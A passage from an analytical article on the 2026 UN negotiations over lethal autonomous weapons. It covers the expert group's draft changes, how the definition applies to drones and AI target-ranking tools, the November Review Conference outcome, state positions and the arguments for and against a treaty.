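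In den Bosch also deleted a paragraph that told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It had appeared in the December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

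More changes followed on the last day. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes "at last minute". In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) attributes the weakening to those two countries. Løvold supports a treaty, but readers can confirm the deletions in the drafts and transcripts.

The restrictions that survived are measures to help states comply with existing law. States should:

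- operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and control;
- set suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible;
- guard against biased data and models, and against automation bias.

The text also states that responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to a machine.

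The drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In den Bosch described the final wording as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and detailing how people exercise them.

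The text defines the weapons by their ability to select and attack targets without an operator, so human control cannot mean that a person approves each target. Control has to come mostly before launch, through the choice of area, time and permitted targets. A commander who limits a drone to one stretch of road for half an hour exercises some control, even if nobody sees the vehicle it hits. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" usually want more than that. The ICRC was still using the phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its appeal during the November conference.

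### Three cases from the war

The table applies the September description to three uses of AI discussed in the context of this war.

| | Does the description cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance on a target the operator chose | No | A person determines the specific target and the timing |
| A drone that selects a target after losing its link | Yes | The software identifies, selects and attacks without an operator |
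| A language model that ranks targets for a commander | Probably not | The commander determines the target and the timing |

The exclusion covers terminal guidance most clearly. It applies even if the tracker drifts from the chosen truck to a tractor, because a person determined the target and the drone missed it. The ordinary law on precautions would still govern the attack, but the September measures would not.

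The Insider reports that the Hornet drone picks its own target after losing contact, which closely fits the description of an autonomous weapon. The same drone is harder to classify when the operator confirms the target, because the description depends on what the system can do, while the exclusion depends on what a person does in a particular attack. The simplest way to reconcile them is to treat the drone as an autonomous weapon on every flight, but apply the measures only when nobody has chosen the target.

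The drone can be covered and still be lawful. A unit might send it along 20 kilometres of road for 40 minutes, list army trucks as the only permitted target and set it to destroy itself afterwards. This would limit the area, the duration and the types of target, and the unit could argue that jamming made a stop command unfeasible. A critic would then have little to object to under the September measures. The dispute would instead be about the older duty of distinction, and whether the software can tell an army truck from a bread van on that road.

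The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where the software was reportedly meant to pick a propane tank, exposes another weakness. If the "specific target" is the station, the planners determined it, and perhaps the timing too, so the exclusion might apply. If it is the tank, the software was meant to determine it. A state that wanted to keep its weapons outside the rules could describe each target as a place and let the software choose what to hit there. Future drafters could close this gap by stating how specific a target must be.

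Because the description refers to loss of life, it seems to exclude air-defence interceptors that attack only unmanned drones, even if no person approves each attack, since they would normally kill nobody. It does cover drones that hunt trucks, because they kill the drivers.

A language model that ranks 200 possible targets cannot strike any of them. If a commander chooses a depot from the list and orders an attack for six o'clock, a person has determined both the target and the timing. Formally, this is true even if the commander spends 20 seconds on the decision and knows nothing about the depot except its rank. The exclusion depends on who determines the target, and the published descriptions of it set no standard for how well that person must check.

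Decision support may also fall outside the negotiations for practical reasons. The CCW regulates weapons, and the group's mandate concerned lethal autonomous weapons. A ranked list of targets is information, like a map or an intelligence report. If states treated every program that produces such information as part of a weapon, they would have to review much of the software in their headquarters, which few governments want to do.

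Under Sari's reading of "combination", the description could cover some of this software after all. If the model's top-ranked target went straight to a drone that attacked it, the model and the drone would be operating together without a human operator, so the description would cover the pair. Whether the rules applied to the model would therefore depend on whether somebody had to press a button before the target went to the drone.

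It is therefore odd that the September text calls for safeguards against automation bias only for autonomous weapons. People are most likely to defer to a machine when they have to approve its suggestions, which happens mainly in decision support. An army could follow every measure in the text while officers at its headquarters approve whatever the software ranks first, although the law of armed conflict would still require them to verify their targets.

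### What states decided in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the week in informal talks instead. Russia blocked adoption in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official giving his personal view in Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

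The table compares several proposals for the expert group's next task with the decision, using figures that 日本時事新聞 compiled from the conference documents.

| | What the group would draft | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
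| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of unsettled legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Løvold reports that a clear majority initially backed the plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but that the wording weakened during the closed talks that followed. On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning it still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Løvold's account of the closed meeting relies on what delegates said, but Rauf also attributes the removal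 of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia.

The press described the result in opposite ways. Inter Press Service called it a dead end, while The Brussels Times ran the headline *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's headline, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), was more accurate.

日本時事新聞 reports, based on the adopted version, that the final document directs the expert group to draft an instrument by consensus, without deciding its nature in advance. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

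States therefore reached an agreement, but not one to negotiate a treaty. The group must now write an instrument, which goes further than its previous task of working on elements of one. States also endorsed the September text. Løvold is right that the future instrument's legal status is unsettled, but the complaint that it has "no clear content" goes too far, because the mandate describes that content.

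Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said further work would determine which weapons states could ban and which they should regulate (The Brussels Times). The mandate permits that work but doesn't require any bans. The often-repeated figure of 128 states is the number of CCW members, not the number that voted in favour. The decision was made by consensus, which means only that no participating state blocked it.

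### Where states stand

Supporters of new rules often cite three numbers. By September, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. In October, 163 states voted for the resolution, but a state could vote for negotiating "an instrument" without wanting it to be binding. Partway through the November conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This last figure is the best measure of support for a treaty, although Stop Killer Robots campaigns for one.

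Austria, among the most impatient states, told a preparatory meeting in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing, and asked for a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama joined Austria in asking for a draft protocol within a year. The non-aligned states also called for a binding instrument.

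In a working paper on 4 November, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that careful use of autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important element of compliance with the law, but said the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide". That position would allow Russia to count programming a drone before launch as human control, even if the drone has no antenna. Russia also said that the CCW, where it can block any outcome, was the best place for these talks and that holding them elsewhere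 would be counterproductive.

Israel voted against the October resolution and has argued in earlier rounds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

China abstained in October. Its delegate said in September that China "supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and wanted a mandate acceptable to all sides. This position is more open than Russia's, but it does not commit China to a binding treaty. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems, which it defined narrowly. One defining feature was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

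Ukraine was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution. In 2025 it warned the UN about "flawed target identification capabilities", but that warning did not commit it to accepting a treaty. Neither Løvold nor The Brussels Times reports what Ukraine wanted from the November conference. Ukraine has reason to want limits on drones like those that hit Zaporizhzhia, but it also has reason to fear that a treaty would restrict its own drones.

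Some American allies are also cautious. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons without any human involvement, but that it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones. It was concerned that rules would achieve little unless states with advanced technology accepted them. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that would preserve the September consensus.

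### The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch

The ICRC asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose effects users cannot predict, with restrictions on the rest. One restriction would limit their targets to "military objectives by nature", according to its working paper on a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

A tank is a military objective by nature because it has no civilian purpose. A civilian van carrying ammunition is not, but it can be a lawful target because of how soldiers are using it. Software can't detect the cargo from the outside of the van. Under the ICRC's rule, a drone without an operator would still be allowed to attack a tank or a marked army truck, but not the van, a petrol station or a house where soldiers were sleeping, even when a person could lawfully order such an attack.

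The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would also prevent an autonomous drone from selecting targets by the label "infantry". This would remove the problem of software that cannot recognise a surrendering soldier, although a drone attack on an army truck would still endanger the soldiers inside. Of all the proposals, the ICRC's best fits what image detectors can and cannot do.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, praised the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations in a 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). After the changes on the final day, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Human Rights Watch called the November result disappointing.

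### Arguments for and against a treaty

Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person, even a lawful target, violates human dignity. A detector treats a soldier as a pattern of pixels, and nobody considers whether that soldier has to die. Critics of this argument reply that an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider its victims as individuals either, and that a dead soldier gains nothing from having been killed by a person. But in the artillery case, someone has at least judged that enemy soldiers are at the map reference now. The dignity objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, so better software cannot answer it, but people who care only about the number of wrongful deaths will find it weak.

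Accountability is a more practical concern. In den Bosch reported that some states want new rules to close a gap they see in humanitarian law, which places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. The September text rules out transferring responsibility to a machine, but this does not make a wrongful strike easier to prove. A treaty could help by requiring states to keep records of what the software detected and which limits the crew set, though governments could also agree to this without one.

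Supporters also fear that autonomous weapons will spread. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in November that they could soon become widely accessible (Inter Press Service), and Armenia regretted that the September text did not address transfer and diversion. A treaty could restrict exports of finished drones. It would do less to restrict the software and small civilian computers that an armed group could assemble itself, because these also have many harmless uses.

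The military objection is that a treaty would restrict the careful side but not its enemy. Ukraine might lose soldiers and territory if it gave up drones that can attack without a link to an operator. States under threat do leave such treaties, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did recently when they withdrew from the ban on anti-personnel mines because of Russia. The objection is strong against a complete ban but weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would still let Ukraine use autonomous drones against tanks and artillery.

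The United States and Russia argue that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. This may be true of steering, because a drone that stays on its target is less likely to hit a nearby house. But the September description already excludes terminal guidance onto a chosen target, so a treaty using that description would preserve this benefit. To justify weapons that select targets, a government would need a comparison of software with human crews, and nobody has published one yet.

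Limits on autonomous weapons are difficult to verify because inspectors cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether its software can select targets, and an army could install different software after an inspection. Arms-control agreements that depend on counting missiles or launchers are therefore a poor model.

Supporters of a treaty can point to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. The protocol has no inspection system, yet 111 states had joined by May 2026. The comparison is limited because armies had much less to gain from blinding lasers than from drones that resist jamming. But a rule can be useful even if nobody can verify compliance in advance. After a strike, investigators may recover code or find that a drone had no antenna, as they did with Russia's Molniya. A treaty would give them a specific rule against which to judge that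 evidence.

The American case for a non-binding document also has some merit, since a protocol is hard to amend when detectors improve. But a government under pressure could quickly abandon a non-binding limit. States could combine the two approaches by putting a few lasting bans in a protocol and technical standards in a separate document that they update regularly.

### Talks outside the CCW

The expert group meets next in March 2027. Because any member can again prevent it from recommending a binding protocol, many supporters of a treaty want to negotiate outside the CCW, as willing states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks the choice will depend on whether the next two years produce meaningful results and whether the majority is prepared to move.

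A separate treaty could have stronger rules because its opponents could not veto the text, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. The United States and Russia have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty reached in the same way would bind Ukraine only if Ukraine joined, and would almost certainly not bind Russia.
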